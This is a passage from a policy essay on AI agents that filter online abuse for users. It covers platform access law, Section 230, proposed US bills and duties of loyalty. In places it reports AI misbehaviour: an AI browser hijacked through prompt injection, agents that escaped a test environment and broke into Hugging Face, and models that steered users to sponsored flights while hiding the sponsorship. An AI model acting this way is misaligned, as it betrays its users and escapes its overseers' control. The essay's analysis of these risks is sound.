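Hogg and colleagues also point out that hiding a post from its target leaves it visible to everyone else. A Bluesky labeller could warn other readers about a false claim, but if 50,000 people see the claim and 2 per cent of them subscribe to the labeller, 49,000 will see no label. People who want to believe the claim are probably the least likely to subscribe.

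The usual reply is that a private filter doesn't stop the platform from removing the post, and that an agent may find and report it sooner than the journalist would. This reply holds if the post breaks a law or one of the platform's rules. Otherwise, she has to answer the post publicly or put up with it.

A bigger worry is that platforms might remove less once users can filter for themselves. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) predicts that platforms may become more willing to leave borderline content up, and treats this as a gain for free speech. But it would hurt people without a filter, and anyone whose reputation suffers because others can read posts about them.

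There is little evidence on whether outside filters take over work from platforms. Bluesky applied three times as many labels in 2025 as in 2024 but took down only twice as many accounts. The company says it is keeping more content up with warnings instead of removing it. But most of the labels were for sexual material, so the figures don't show that Bluesky has become more tolerant of abuse.

### Reports that nobody files

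Filters could also deprive moderators of information. In October 2025, Bluesky began putting toxic replies behind an extra click unless they came from someone the reader follows. Daily reports of anti-social behaviour then fell by about 79 per cent, though Bluesky also introduced new reporting categories late in the year, which may explain some of the fall. Bluesky takes the fall as a sign that people are encountering much less toxicity, which is probably right. But the replies were still on the site, and moderators received far fewer complaints about the people who wrote them.

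Bluesky at least knows which replies its own system has hidden, but when an outside agent quarantines a message, the platform may learn nothing about it. Other readers of a public reply can make up for some of the lost reports. If each of 200 readers has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the reply, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. If filters hide it from half of them, the chance falls to 63 per cent. The recipient of a direct message is usually the only person who can report it. If her agent only hides it, the sender can go on to harass somebody else without the platform knowing.

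The agent can prevent this by picking out the serious messages in quarantine and preparing reports for its user to approve. It might even increase the total number of reports. Only about 3 per cent of Bluesky's users reported anything in 2025, and many of the others may have found reporting too much trouble.

### Shared blocklists

With a shared blocklist, one person compiles a list of abusive accounts, and everyone who subscribes to it blocks them all. Block Together offered this on Twitter from 2015 until Twitter ended the export feature it depended on.

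For a 2018 study of Twitter blocklists, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues interviewed people who used the lists and people who were on them. The lists gave targets of harassment some protection, but many of the people on the lists felt they had been blocked unfairly.

A mistake on a shared list does more damage than a mistake by a personal filter because it applies to every subscriber. Suppose a list of 10,000 accounts has 2,000 subscribers and includes 5 per cent of those accounts by mistake. Then 500 people each wrongly lose contact with 2,000 others. If a journalist's own agent makes the same mistake about someone, that person loses contact only with her.

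Zuckerman and Brickman overlook people blocked by mistake when they conclude that users, advertisers and the platform all benefit from Block Party and only harassers lose. Block Party also gave users access to lists of known harassers, which could include people wrongly, and some of the people it blocked for liking an offensive tweet may have tapped "like" by accident.

Whole communities use blocklists too. The fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers, many of which run Mastodon. A server's moderators can block another server, which cuts off everyone on it. Moderators interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) said shared lists saved time and helped new servers get started. One worked on a small server and had no time to update its list by hand. Another thought blocking too much was far less risky than letting harassment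 through. Several still recommended checking other people's lists for mistakes, and two recorded a reason for each block, which would make mistakes easier to find later.

Blocking is now very common on Bluesky, where anyone can publish a blocklist. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of it. According to Queen Mary University of London, the researchers found that community blocking far exceeds the company's own moderation and affects the visibility of more than 90 per cent of content. Presumably a post counts as affected if even a few people have blocked its author, since the figure can't mean that most users are unable to see most posts.

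The blocked accounts tended to be among the most active, popular, toxic and politically engaged. Being blocked didn't make them less active or popular. This is reassuring for people listed by mistake, but it also means that blocking doesn't deter harassers. However, these are averages for accounts that were often already popular. A newcomer with 30 followers could lose much more from appearing on a widely used list.

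Harassers also misuse lists. Bluesky users reported lists 119,344 times in 2025, and the company found that some people were using list names to abuse others. When somebody reports a list, software now checks its title and description and, if they are toxic, hides the list from everyone except its creator. This check wouldn't catch a list with a harmless name that someone had filled with people they disliked. An agent that uses a shared list should therefore treat it as one piece of evidence about a sender, and quarantine that sender's messages instead of blocking the account.

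### Who does the work

Another objection is that middleware makes victims do a job that platforms should do. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, made a broader version of this argument at a Knight First Amendment Institute event in 2026. He said that platforms know far more than their users and exploit the difference, and that treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now" (Tyler, 2026, *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*).

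Zuckerman, who was on stage with him, called middleware "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution" but thought it could show that platforms might work differently. He and Brickman report that within a month of their laboratory releasing a tool that explained why each post was in a user's feed, Facebook introduced a similar feature. They doubt that Facebook copied the tool, but suspect that seeing it in use may have settled a debate inside the company. This is only an anecdote, and Twitter responded very differently to Block Party.

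Surveys suggest that many people want control over moderation. Luther and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey of 984 US adults, published by Jhaver and Amy Zhang in 2023, in which people preferred personal moderation tools to moderation by platforms for content that breaks social norms. That preference is reasonable for material that only offends the person who sees it, but it is a poor guide when somebody publishes another person's address, because readers' settings can't protect the person whose address was published.

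How much work users have to do also depends on the tool. Subscribing to a labeller takes much less effort than maintaining a word list, but it passes the work to the labeller's moderators, who may be reading abuse unpaid. An AI agent could reduce the work for users and moderators, but someone would still have to check for its mistakes, usually the person under attack.

### Separate realities

Hogg and colleagues say the most common criticism of middleware is that it would split society further. If people choose their own filters, they may avoid views they dislike and stop sharing a common set of facts. A fact-checking label would reach only people who had already chosen to trust the fact-checker.

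This objection is stronger against outside ranking than against filtering abuse. The journalist is no less informed when her agent hides 500 messages calling her an idiot, but she is if it also hides messages from readers who have found an error in her article. A politician's filter could likewise hide constituents' complaints. Platforms already show each user a different feed, so rejecting middleware wouldn't give people a single shared view of the world. In the experiment on X, outside software that moved hostile political posts down the feed made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

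A right to speak doesn't oblige anyone else to read what is said. A few participants in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* thought others shouldn't be able to reduce how much offensive speech they see, because everybody should be more open-minded. But it would be odd to expect the journalist to read death threats for that reason.

Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring whether each service connects people who disagree or drives them apart. Services that scored badly could carry a warning or lose their certification. But whoever chose the measure would gain some of the power over speech that middleware was supposed to disperse.

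### Platforms' own controls

Platforms could instead give users more control themselves. Bluesky lets people hide replies to their posts and detach their posts from those that quote them, which can limit a pile-on. It also puts toxic replies behind an extra click, which reduces the number of onlookers who see the abuse, something a private agent can't do. A platform also doesn't need to send anyone's messages to another company, and it can't lose access to its own data.

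A platform that provides the filter also decides what counts as toxic. Bluesky's system exempts accounts the reader follows, but that won't help a new source whose reply it misjudges. Hogg and colleagues accept that built-in controls would avoid many of middleware's complications, but argue that no global company has managed to meet the needs of billions of different users. Many of Instagram's built-in controls also failed when researchers tested them.

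In *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, the legal scholar Madhavi Singh (2025) proposes that the law require platforms to give all outside services the same API access and forbid platforms to offer their own recommendation algorithms. Otherwise, she argues, power could become concentrated again. If lawmakers applied the same ban to abuse filters, anyone who didn't choose an outside filter would have no filter at all.

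That could be most people, since Hogg and colleagues think many users may never look for an outside service. Bluesky's own moderation covers every new user of its app from the start. Platforms therefore need to keep providing a basic filter and removing threats and private details for everyone. An outside agent is more useful to someone like the journalist, who receives far more abuse than an ordinary user and can't shut out strangers.

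## Can a platform shut a user's agent out?

An outside agent can protect the journalist only if it can reach her account. Suppose she gives it access, and the platform tells the agent's maker to stop. She could argue that the agent does only what she is allowed to do by hand, so her consent should be enough. The platform could reply that it owns the computers, that the agent also reads what other people write, and that a badly built agent puts accounts at risk.

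US courts have considered this conflict mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The main cases concern a social media aggregator and a shopping assistant. No court seems to have ruled yet on an agent that protects someone from abuse.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. With its users' permission, it also sent promotional messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2008 and blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and carried on.

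In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after the letter. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* explains, a platform could revoke an outside service's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords. The court compared Facebook to a bank, which can ban a person who turns up with a shotgun even if a customer has lent him the key to her safe deposit box.

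Facebook's letter was enough, though, without proof that Power was as dangerous as a man with a shotgun. If the same rule applied to every protective agent, a platform could end the journalist's protection by writing to the company that provides it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon tried to use this rule against Comet, the AI browser that researchers had hijacked with a Reddit comment. Comet's optional assistant can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. Amazon had told Comet's maker, Perplexity, that it didn't allow this. Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it within 24 hours (reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In a cease-and-desist letter that October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as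 Google Chrome and respect Amazon's decisions about agents, and it sued in November.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. Relying on Power Ventures, she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the CFAA and a similar California law. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy all the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

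An order like this could especially harm someone facing abuse. If a court told the maker of a protective agent to destroy everything the agent had collected from a platform, that might include threats saved for the police. The journalist should therefore keep her own copy of the evidence.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains the reasoning, which depends on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the user's browser carries out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

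The court read "access" in the CFAA to mean a person entering a computer system. The assistant can't be that person because it is a tool, however advanced. Perplexity can't be either, because its servers didn't enter Amazon's system. The user entered it, with the assistant's help. California's law defines access more broadly, but Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

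The judges said the Power Ventures case was different because Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals. They thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, including the risk that the assistant might not pick the best product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

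### What the ruling leaves open

The court assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's law blog). They suggested that the result might differ if an agent had more autonomy or if its maker's servers contacted the website directly. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, they also didn't decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, because they had already found that it hadn't accessed anything.

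Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow its rulings. This matters for the journalist's replies on X, because X's terms have required disputes to be brought in Texas courts since 2024.

According to Yona, a legal writer for FindLaw, Amazon asked on 18 August for a rehearing by a larger group of judges, and the court refused on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon could prove that those servers had contacted Amazon's directly, that would remove the factual basis for the August ruling. There doesn't appear to be a decision on the new complaint yet.

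### Why the agent's design matters

For now, the risk under anti-hacking law depends heavily on which computer contacts the platform. In the earlier case Meta v. BrandTotal, a court declined to treat a browser extension as accessing Meta's servers when it passively collected data already on the user's computer. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, describes Comet's assistant as more active than that extension but similar in the way that mattered. The table applies these cases to four ways of building a protective agent.

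| Design | What contacts the platform | Closest case | Anti-hacking risk for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension that blurs replies already on the page | The user's browser | BrandTotal | Low |
| AI browser that clicks "hide" or "report" | The user's browser | Amazon v. Perplexity | Fairly low, but unsettled |
| Cloud service that logs in as the user | The maker's servers | Power Ventures | High once the platform objects |
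| Service that uses the platform's API | The maker's servers, with permission | Power Ventures | Low until the platform withdraws permission |

The safer designs are less useful at night. If a pile-on starts while the journalist is asleep and her laptop is off, an agent in her browser can't hide anything or wake her if there is a threat. A cloud service could, but the platform would have a stronger case against its maker. She could leave a computer running at home, though most people won't.

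An agent that works for eight hours without instructions also has more autonomy than an assistant that looks for a product when somebody asks. The Ninth Circuit left open whether greater autonomy matters, so running the agent at home might not remove the legal risk.

### What platforms can still do

A platform that can't use anti-hacking law can still rely on its contract. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from enforcing its terms of service. A platform's terms bind the journalist because she accepted them when she opened her account, and they may also bind the agent's maker if it has an account. Ropes & Gray point out that a company can also face claims for unfair competition or for interfering with a platform's computers. In California, an interference claim requires some damage or disruption to the computers, which would be hard to show for an agent that reads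 2,000 replies.

A platform that loses under anti-hacking law can still win on contract. In 2022, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public information from LinkedIn probably didn't break the CFAA. The district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

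A platform can also block the agent technically, without going to court. In September Amazon shut out Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. This put Meta in the position Power Ventures had been in with Facebook. Users saw a message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the terms they had agreed to. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse couldn't see people's passwords.

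A maker of protective agents has to decide whether its agent should identify itself. If it does, the platform can easily block it. If it doesn't, the platform can accuse the maker of deception, and the agent may stop working whenever the platform gets better at detecting it. Comet recovered from Amazon's barrier in a day, but an entire pile-on could happen during a day without a filter.

A platform's harshest option is to suspend the user. A journalist who loses her account on X loses her readers there and a way for sources to reach her, which may be what her abusers wanted, whereas a shopper who loses an Amazon account can buy things elsewhere. In 2021 Facebook permanently disabled the accounts of Louis Barclay, a British developer whose browser extension let people unfollow all their friends, groups and pages at once. Even a small risk of suspension may put people off using an agent, however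 strong its maker's legal position.

### Immunity for filtering tools

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law best known for shielding platforms from liability for what users post, also gives makers of filters some protection. Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects providers and users of an "interactive computer service" from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to certain material, including anything the provider or user considers "harassing" or "otherwise objectionable".

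The Ninth Circuit applied this to security software in Zango v. Kaspersky (2009). Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed software that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's security program treated Zango's software as harmful and blocked it, so Zango sued. The court decided Kaspersky was immune, even though Congress had written the immunity more for websites and internet providers than for antivirus companies. If an abuser sued the maker of the journalist's agent for hiding his messages, the maker could use the same defence.

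In Enigma v. Malwarebytes (2019), the same court held that the immunity doesn't cover blocking meant to harm a competitor. Malwarebytes had flagged programs made by Enigma, a competitor, as "potentially unwanted", and Enigma alleged that it had done so to win customers. Most abusers don't compete with the company that makes the filter, but an agent that hid every post recommending another company's agent could lose its protection.

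The plaintiffs in both cases were companies whose software a filter had blocked. It is less clear whether the immunity protects a filter's maker when a platform sues it for breaking the platform's terms or entering its computers without permission. The maker could argue that the platform is trying to hold it liable for providing a filter. The platform could answer that it objects to how the filter gets access, and would object equally to a tool that got access the same way but hid nothing.

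The immunity would also cover only part of what a protective agent does, because hiding a message restricts access to it, but saving it as evidence, reporting it to the platform and replying to it don't. Even if a court clearly upheld the immunity, a platform could still block the agent by technical means, since immunity from a lawsuit doesn't oblige the platform to give the agent access.

This immunity is also in some tension with the Amazon ruling. Kaspersky qualified as an interactive computer service partly because its customers' programs connected to its servers for updates. Software that runs entirely on the journalist's laptop carries the least risk under the CFAA, but its maker might not qualify for the immunity. A design like Comet's, in which the maker's servers send instructions to the user's browser, might satisfy both the immunity's requirements and the Amazon ruling.

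### Zuckerman v. Meta

Ethan Zuckerman, the middleware researcher, asked a court to decide whether Section 230 protects a tool from the platform it works on. He wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a new version of Barclay's extension. It would nearly empty users' Facebook feeds and let them donate data to a study of the effects. Meta had threatened to sue Barclay, and Zuckerman feared it would sue him too.

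The Knight First Amendment Institute sued Meta on Zuckerman's behalf on 1 May 2024. According to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he asked the court to declare that Section 230 made him immune or, failing that, that his planned tool broke neither Meta's terms nor the anti-hacking laws. The judge dismissed the case on 22 November 2024 because he hadn't yet built the tool and it might still change. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he can sue again.

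Developers therefore can't get an answer before building a tool, and once they release it they risk a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. A large company such as Perplexity can bear that risk, but somebody making a free filter for harassed journalists probably can't.

The case for a protective agent would be stronger than Zuckerman's in one respect. He had to argue that people could find their ordinary Facebook feed objectionable, whereas a protective agent would filter harassing material, which the statute names.

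### Two bills that would open the door

Congress could settle the question by giving users a right to use their own software on platforms. Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June. It would let users of large platforms appoint a "custodial user agent", meaning software they authorise to act for them within set limits, with a record of its actions and a way to revoke its authority. Platforms would have to provide an interface through which the agent could manage the user's interactions, posts and settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent would also owe its user a duty of loyalty that no contract could waive.

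Warner is also sponsoring a narrower bill, *Sammy's Law*, with Senators Jon Husted and Katie Britt. It would require large social media platforms to open an API to safety software that a child or parent has chosen. The table compares the June draft of the AI AGENT Act with the Senate text of Sammy's Law.

| | AI AGENT Act | Sammy's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can appoint the software | Any user | Users under 17, or a parent if the child is under 13 |
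| Size of platform | More than 50 million US customers or subscribers | More than 100 million monthly users worldwide, or $1 billion in yearly revenue |
| Purpose | Whatever the user delegates | Only protecting the child from harm |
| Oversight | Registration with the FTC | Registration with the FTC and a yearly independent audit |
| Fees platforms may charge | Reasonable fees for heavy use | None mentioned |
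| Progress | Introduced on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051 | Introduced in the Senate; a House committee reported it in March 2026 |

Neither bill appears to have become law. The official record shows that the Senate referred S. 5051 to its commerce committee, where the details may change.

The AI AGENT Act would help the journalist more, since Sammy's Law doesn't cover adults. The Act would have let Block Party challenge the price that drove it out, because platforms could charge only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. They also couldn't change an interface or their terms to shut agents out unreasonably. Smaller networks would be exempt.

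Platforms could still refuse an agent that isn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or one that fails their security and privacy standards. In the last case, the June draft requires the platform to explain the refusal to the agent's maker and to the FTC. The maker would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal, but the platform could keep the agent out in the meantime, so even a successful appeal would come too late for someone in the middle of a pile-on.

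The registration rule would also apply to people who run an agent only for themselves. If the journalist set up her own filter with an open-source model, she would have to register with the FTC before the filter could use the interface. The draft lets the FTC accept a maker's own statement of compliance, which might make registration quick, but it also gives the agency up to 180 days to evaluate each registration.

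Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act on the platform as the user. Comet works this way. If the bill passed, platforms might argue that agents no longer had any reason to avoid the official interface, and a court might be less sympathetic to an agent that avoided it.

Sammy's Law is more specific about abuse. Software covered by the law could alert a parent to harassment, violence or the sharing of the child's address, but could disclose only what a reasonable parent would need to understand the risk. It would have to delete most data within five days of receiving it. That would protect the child's privacy, but a stalking case may depend on messages from several months. The software could keep data longer if it had passed that data to the child or parent, so it would need to identify evidence and pass it on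 within the five days.

A platform could limit data transfers to one an hour, so software that relied on them might not see a threat until an hour after the child did. For encrypted messages, which the platform can't read, the bill requires a separate interface that sends a copy to the chosen software at the same time, without giving the platform access.

### Objections to the bills

The most serious objection to both bills is that attackers can also use any new way into a platform. Warner introduced S. 5051 on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No user had authorized those agents, so the incident is poor evidence about registered ones. But an abuser could hijack a registered agent through prompt injection and then use an interface that the platform can't close without giving reasons.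 Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open how much mandatory access would increase this risk.

Neither bill would fully solve the privacy problem that Keller raised about other people's messages. The AI AGENT Act would let an agent use data only as needed for its service, and would forbid using it for advertising. Sammy's Law would forbid companies from selling children's data. These rules restrict what companies do with messages after collecting them, but give the sender no say in whether an agent collects them.

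Under Sammy's Law, a 15-year-old could appoint safety software herself, and it could then disclose information to her parents. If she were being bullied for being gay, a report about the harassment could reveal her sexuality to them, so she might put up with the bullying rather than use the software.

Compliance could also be expensive for small companies. The AI AGENT Act would count each affected user separately when setting fines. The FTC currently cites a maximum of $53,088 per violation for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. At that rate, a platform that unlawfully shut out an agent with 1,000 users could face a penalty of about $53 million, and so could an agent's maker that broke its duties to those users. The platform could probably pay, but a charity that makes a filter couldn't. Under Sammy's Law, the charity would also have to pay for a yearly audit.

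In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that the technology is ready. Warner's June draft bill requires agents to keep real-time records, but Goodman argues that there is still no reliable way to record why an agent did something. It is also hard to verify that an agent has stayed faithful to its user. She thinks a law could push developers to solve these problems if the government has enough capacity to support the work. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) said it was publishing the draft to get comments from experts and the public before he introduced the bill.

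The record-keeping problem may be easier to manage for a protective agent than for a shopping agent. A log can reliably show which message the agent hid and when, and the journalist can restore the message without knowing the agent's real reason for hiding it. The problem is more serious when the agent posts a public reply that she can't take back.

Goodman also questions whether the FTC is independent enough to run the register. In Trump v. Slaughter (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. A government that disliked the journalist's reporting, or how an agent filtered its supporters' messages, might pressure the FTC to remove that agent from the register.

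Goodman says the Act avoids the most serious free-speech objections because it concerns only commerce, but the draft also covers social media and users' own posts, so it wouldn't avoid them entirely. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court strongly signalled that the US constitution protects platforms' choices about moderating content. A platform might argue that it shouldn't have to help outsiders undo those choices. That argument is weaker against an agent that hides replies only from the person it serves, because the platform can still show them to everyone else.

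### Access laws in the EU and Utah

The EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) already requires the large platform companies it calls gatekeepers to give users, and anyone they authorise, free and continuous access to the data those users have provided or generated. The duty covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but not X, which the European Commission decided in 2024 was not a gatekeeper.

This right would do little for a protective agent. A stranger's insult may not count as data that the journalist provided or generated. Even if it does, receiving a copy wouldn't let her agent hide the original or block the sender. The Act also requires gatekeepers to make some services work with competitors' products, but for communication between users this covers messaging apps such as WhatsApp, not social networks. Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to enforce such duties against Meta and Apple.

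Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 with a start date of July 2026, requires social media companies to let people share their data, including their posts and connections, with other services through an open interface. Its main aim is to make switching networks easier. The act could help the journalist move to a network that allows outside filters, but it doesn't clearly give an agent the right to act for her on the network she already uses.

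States might go further if Congress doesn't act. Sammy's Law would bar states from requiring platforms to open similar interfaces for children's safety software, while the AI AGENT Act would override only state laws that conflict with it. Under either bill, a state could still give adults stronger rights to use protective agents, as long as its law didn't contradict the federal one.

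## Whom does the agent serve, and who answers for its mistakes?

Even if the law lets an agent into the journalist's account, the agent may still not work for her. Someone else usually builds and runs it, and perhaps pays for it. Their interests mostly match hers, since nobody gains from showing her death threats, but they can differ over particular messages and what happens to her data.

### Who else the agent may serve

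A platform could supply the agent. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect this to be the usual arrangement, because platforms already have the users, the data and the money. They contrast "platform agents", which a platform company controls for its own benefit, with "agent advocates", which act only for their users, as a lawyer acts for a client. A platform agent is more like a matchmaker, who mediates between two sides. The journalist's abusers are also the platform's customers. The platform's agent might readily hide insults, which keeps her on the site, but seldom report them, because each report takes staff time and may lose the platform a user.

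An independent provider might sell advertising, and a record of what frightens someone would help it target adverts. Meta already states that it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise adverts, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). A provider with similar terms could use a stalking victim's filter settings to show them adverts for door locks.

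Models will often favour a company over a user if the company asks them to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models act as flight-booking agents for a company whose instructions suggested favouring airlines that paid it commission. Of 23 models, 18 recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Claude 4.5 Opus did so only 28 per cent of the time, but when tested on disclosure, it failed to mention the sponsorship in 98 per cent of cases.

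Users can resist this if they know about it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short user instruction removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, though the paper treats harmful products as an exception. Asking for a comparison of messages is harder for the journalist than asking for a table of every fare is for a traveller, because she doesn't know that some of the messages exist.

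An employer or sports body that pays for the agent has its own interests. The journalist's newspaper has good reason to want to know about threats to its staff, but if it can read her quarantined messages, it may also learn who her sources are or find a message about a job elsewhere. FIFA might want to hide a fan's complaint about ticket prices even if a player would be happy to leave it up.

Kapoor and colleagues propose running advocates on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, using models that platforms don't own. They also want open technical standards and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking advocates. But they concede that the makers of advocates face the same commercial incentives as everyone else, and may start with a product that serves the user and change it later.

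### A duty of loyalty

Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, hold power over someone's interests and must put those interests ahead of their own. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants to hold conversational agents to the same standard. Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone a duty by pointing out that the companies that design and deploy it can. Placing the duty on companies also makes sense because their self-interest is a more obvious danger than the agent's. Human agents mostly betray people out of self-interest, but Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds only limited, though growing, evidence of self-interest in AI agents.

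*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) sets out four duties for developers whose users come to rely on them. Loyalty would forbid the journalist's provider from tuning its filter to please advertisers. Care would require it to look for missed threats across all its users, since no single user can see the pattern. Good faith would limit its reasons for changing the agent, and candour would require it to warn her before an update made the filter stricter.

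A conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if it does no harm. A trustee who puts a trust's money into her own business is in breach even if the investment makes a profit. So the journalist wouldn't have to prove that she had missed a message. Lange argues that a developer must eliminate the conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if neither is possible. A provider could stop selling adverts, or keep its advertising staff away from decisions about the filter. If neither worked, it would have to stop using the agent to earn advertising money. Current law doesn't generally impose such duties on the providers of AI agents, though the AI AGENT Act would create a duty of loyalty.

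The strongest practical objection is that loyalty is hard to audit. Goodman points out that an agent that plausibly misreads what a user wants can look just like one that favours its maker. Suppose a platform's agent hides a post urging people to leave the platform. It may have mistaken the post for spam, or the platform may have trained it to hide such posts. The agent's log may not show which. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents can draw different conclusions from the same data, and warns that their decisions may depend on prior beliefs missing from the record.

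An auditor can learn more by comparing many decisions. It could send the agent harmless messages criticising its provider and otherwise identical ones criticising another company. If the agent hides 10 per cent of the messages about its provider and 5 per cent of the others, the auditor needs about 430 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This test would reveal only a bias the auditor had thought to look for, and would not show whether anybody intended it.

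The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if companies can't ensure their agents' loyalty, that is a reason not to deploy the agents, not a reason to leave them unregulated. The argument is persuasive for an agent that reports people or replies in public, but less so for one that only quarantines messages, because the journalist can open the quarantine folder and check.

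### When a parent and a teenager disagree

A duty of loyalty doesn't help if two people both have a claim to be the principal, and Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work. Suppose the journalist has a 15-year-old son whose classmates are abusing him online. She wants to read the messages, and he wants the agent to hide the abuse and tell her nothing.

Erickson counts parents among fiduciaries. That gives the mother a reason to be involved, but it also means she should act in her son's interests, not just satisfy her curiosity. A well-designed agent could tell her about a threat against him without showing her the conversation. It could show him exactly what she can see and record each time she looks. For anything short of serious danger, he could choose another adult to receive the alerts, which matters if the abuse would reveal something he hasn't told his parents. His control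 could increase with age.

Hidden monitoring would probably work worst. If he discovered it, he could move his conversations to an account the agent doesn't cover, where nobody would notice a threat.

No setting can determine which of them is right about how much she should know. The agent also cannot reliably tell a worried parent from a controlling one, or stop a parent from picking up an unlocked phone.

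### When an abuser controls the device

A violent partner can control the agent through the person it serves. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) describes a woman whose partner wants to see her location at all times. She asks an AI assistant to write him an apology for refusing, with a promise to keep her location on. The apology would serve him, even though she asked for it. She might tell a protective agent to unblock him under the same pressure.

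*Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) notes that people who monitor a partner often have access to shared devices and accounts, including the partner's phone. A victim can't always escape this by buying new devices. One question that Prakash and colleagues collected came from someone who couldn't afford to replace the phone, tablet, laptop and desktop their ex-husband was tracking.

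The agent's own records are dangerous if an abuser can read them, because a file of saved threats suggests that the victim is preparing to go to the police. Developers of tools for victims don't always take privacy seriously. *Same violence, different answer* cites a review in which 16 of 36 domestic-violence chatbots had no privacy policy.

Software can sometimes detect that someone other than the owner is using a phone. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) describes a system that does this and records what that person does. It doesn't try to infer who they are, what they intend or whether they are abusive, and often they will be doing nothing harmful. An agent could use such a signal to lock its evidence folder whenever someone else used the phone. The folder would also lock when a child borrowed it, but that would be a tolerable nuisance. The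 signal wouldn't help when the victim herself is typing what her partner tells her to.

If an abusive partner can get into a woman's phone, her agent could store evidence with a lawyer or support organisation and leave no trace on the phone. It could also wait a day before lifting a block on anyone she has named as dangerous. But the delay would also apply when she wants the block lifted herself, perhaps to arrange for him to collect the children, and he may punish her if he sees the agent refuse. The agent could instead pretend to obey while still saving his messages, but he might do something worse if he found out. She should make these choices in advance, from a safe device and with a specialist adviser. Some people would be safer with no protective agent on the phone.

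### What the law starts from

Under agency law, a client is generally liable for what a human agent does with her authority, and the agent can be liable too. Software isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and courts have to look for the people and companies behind it.

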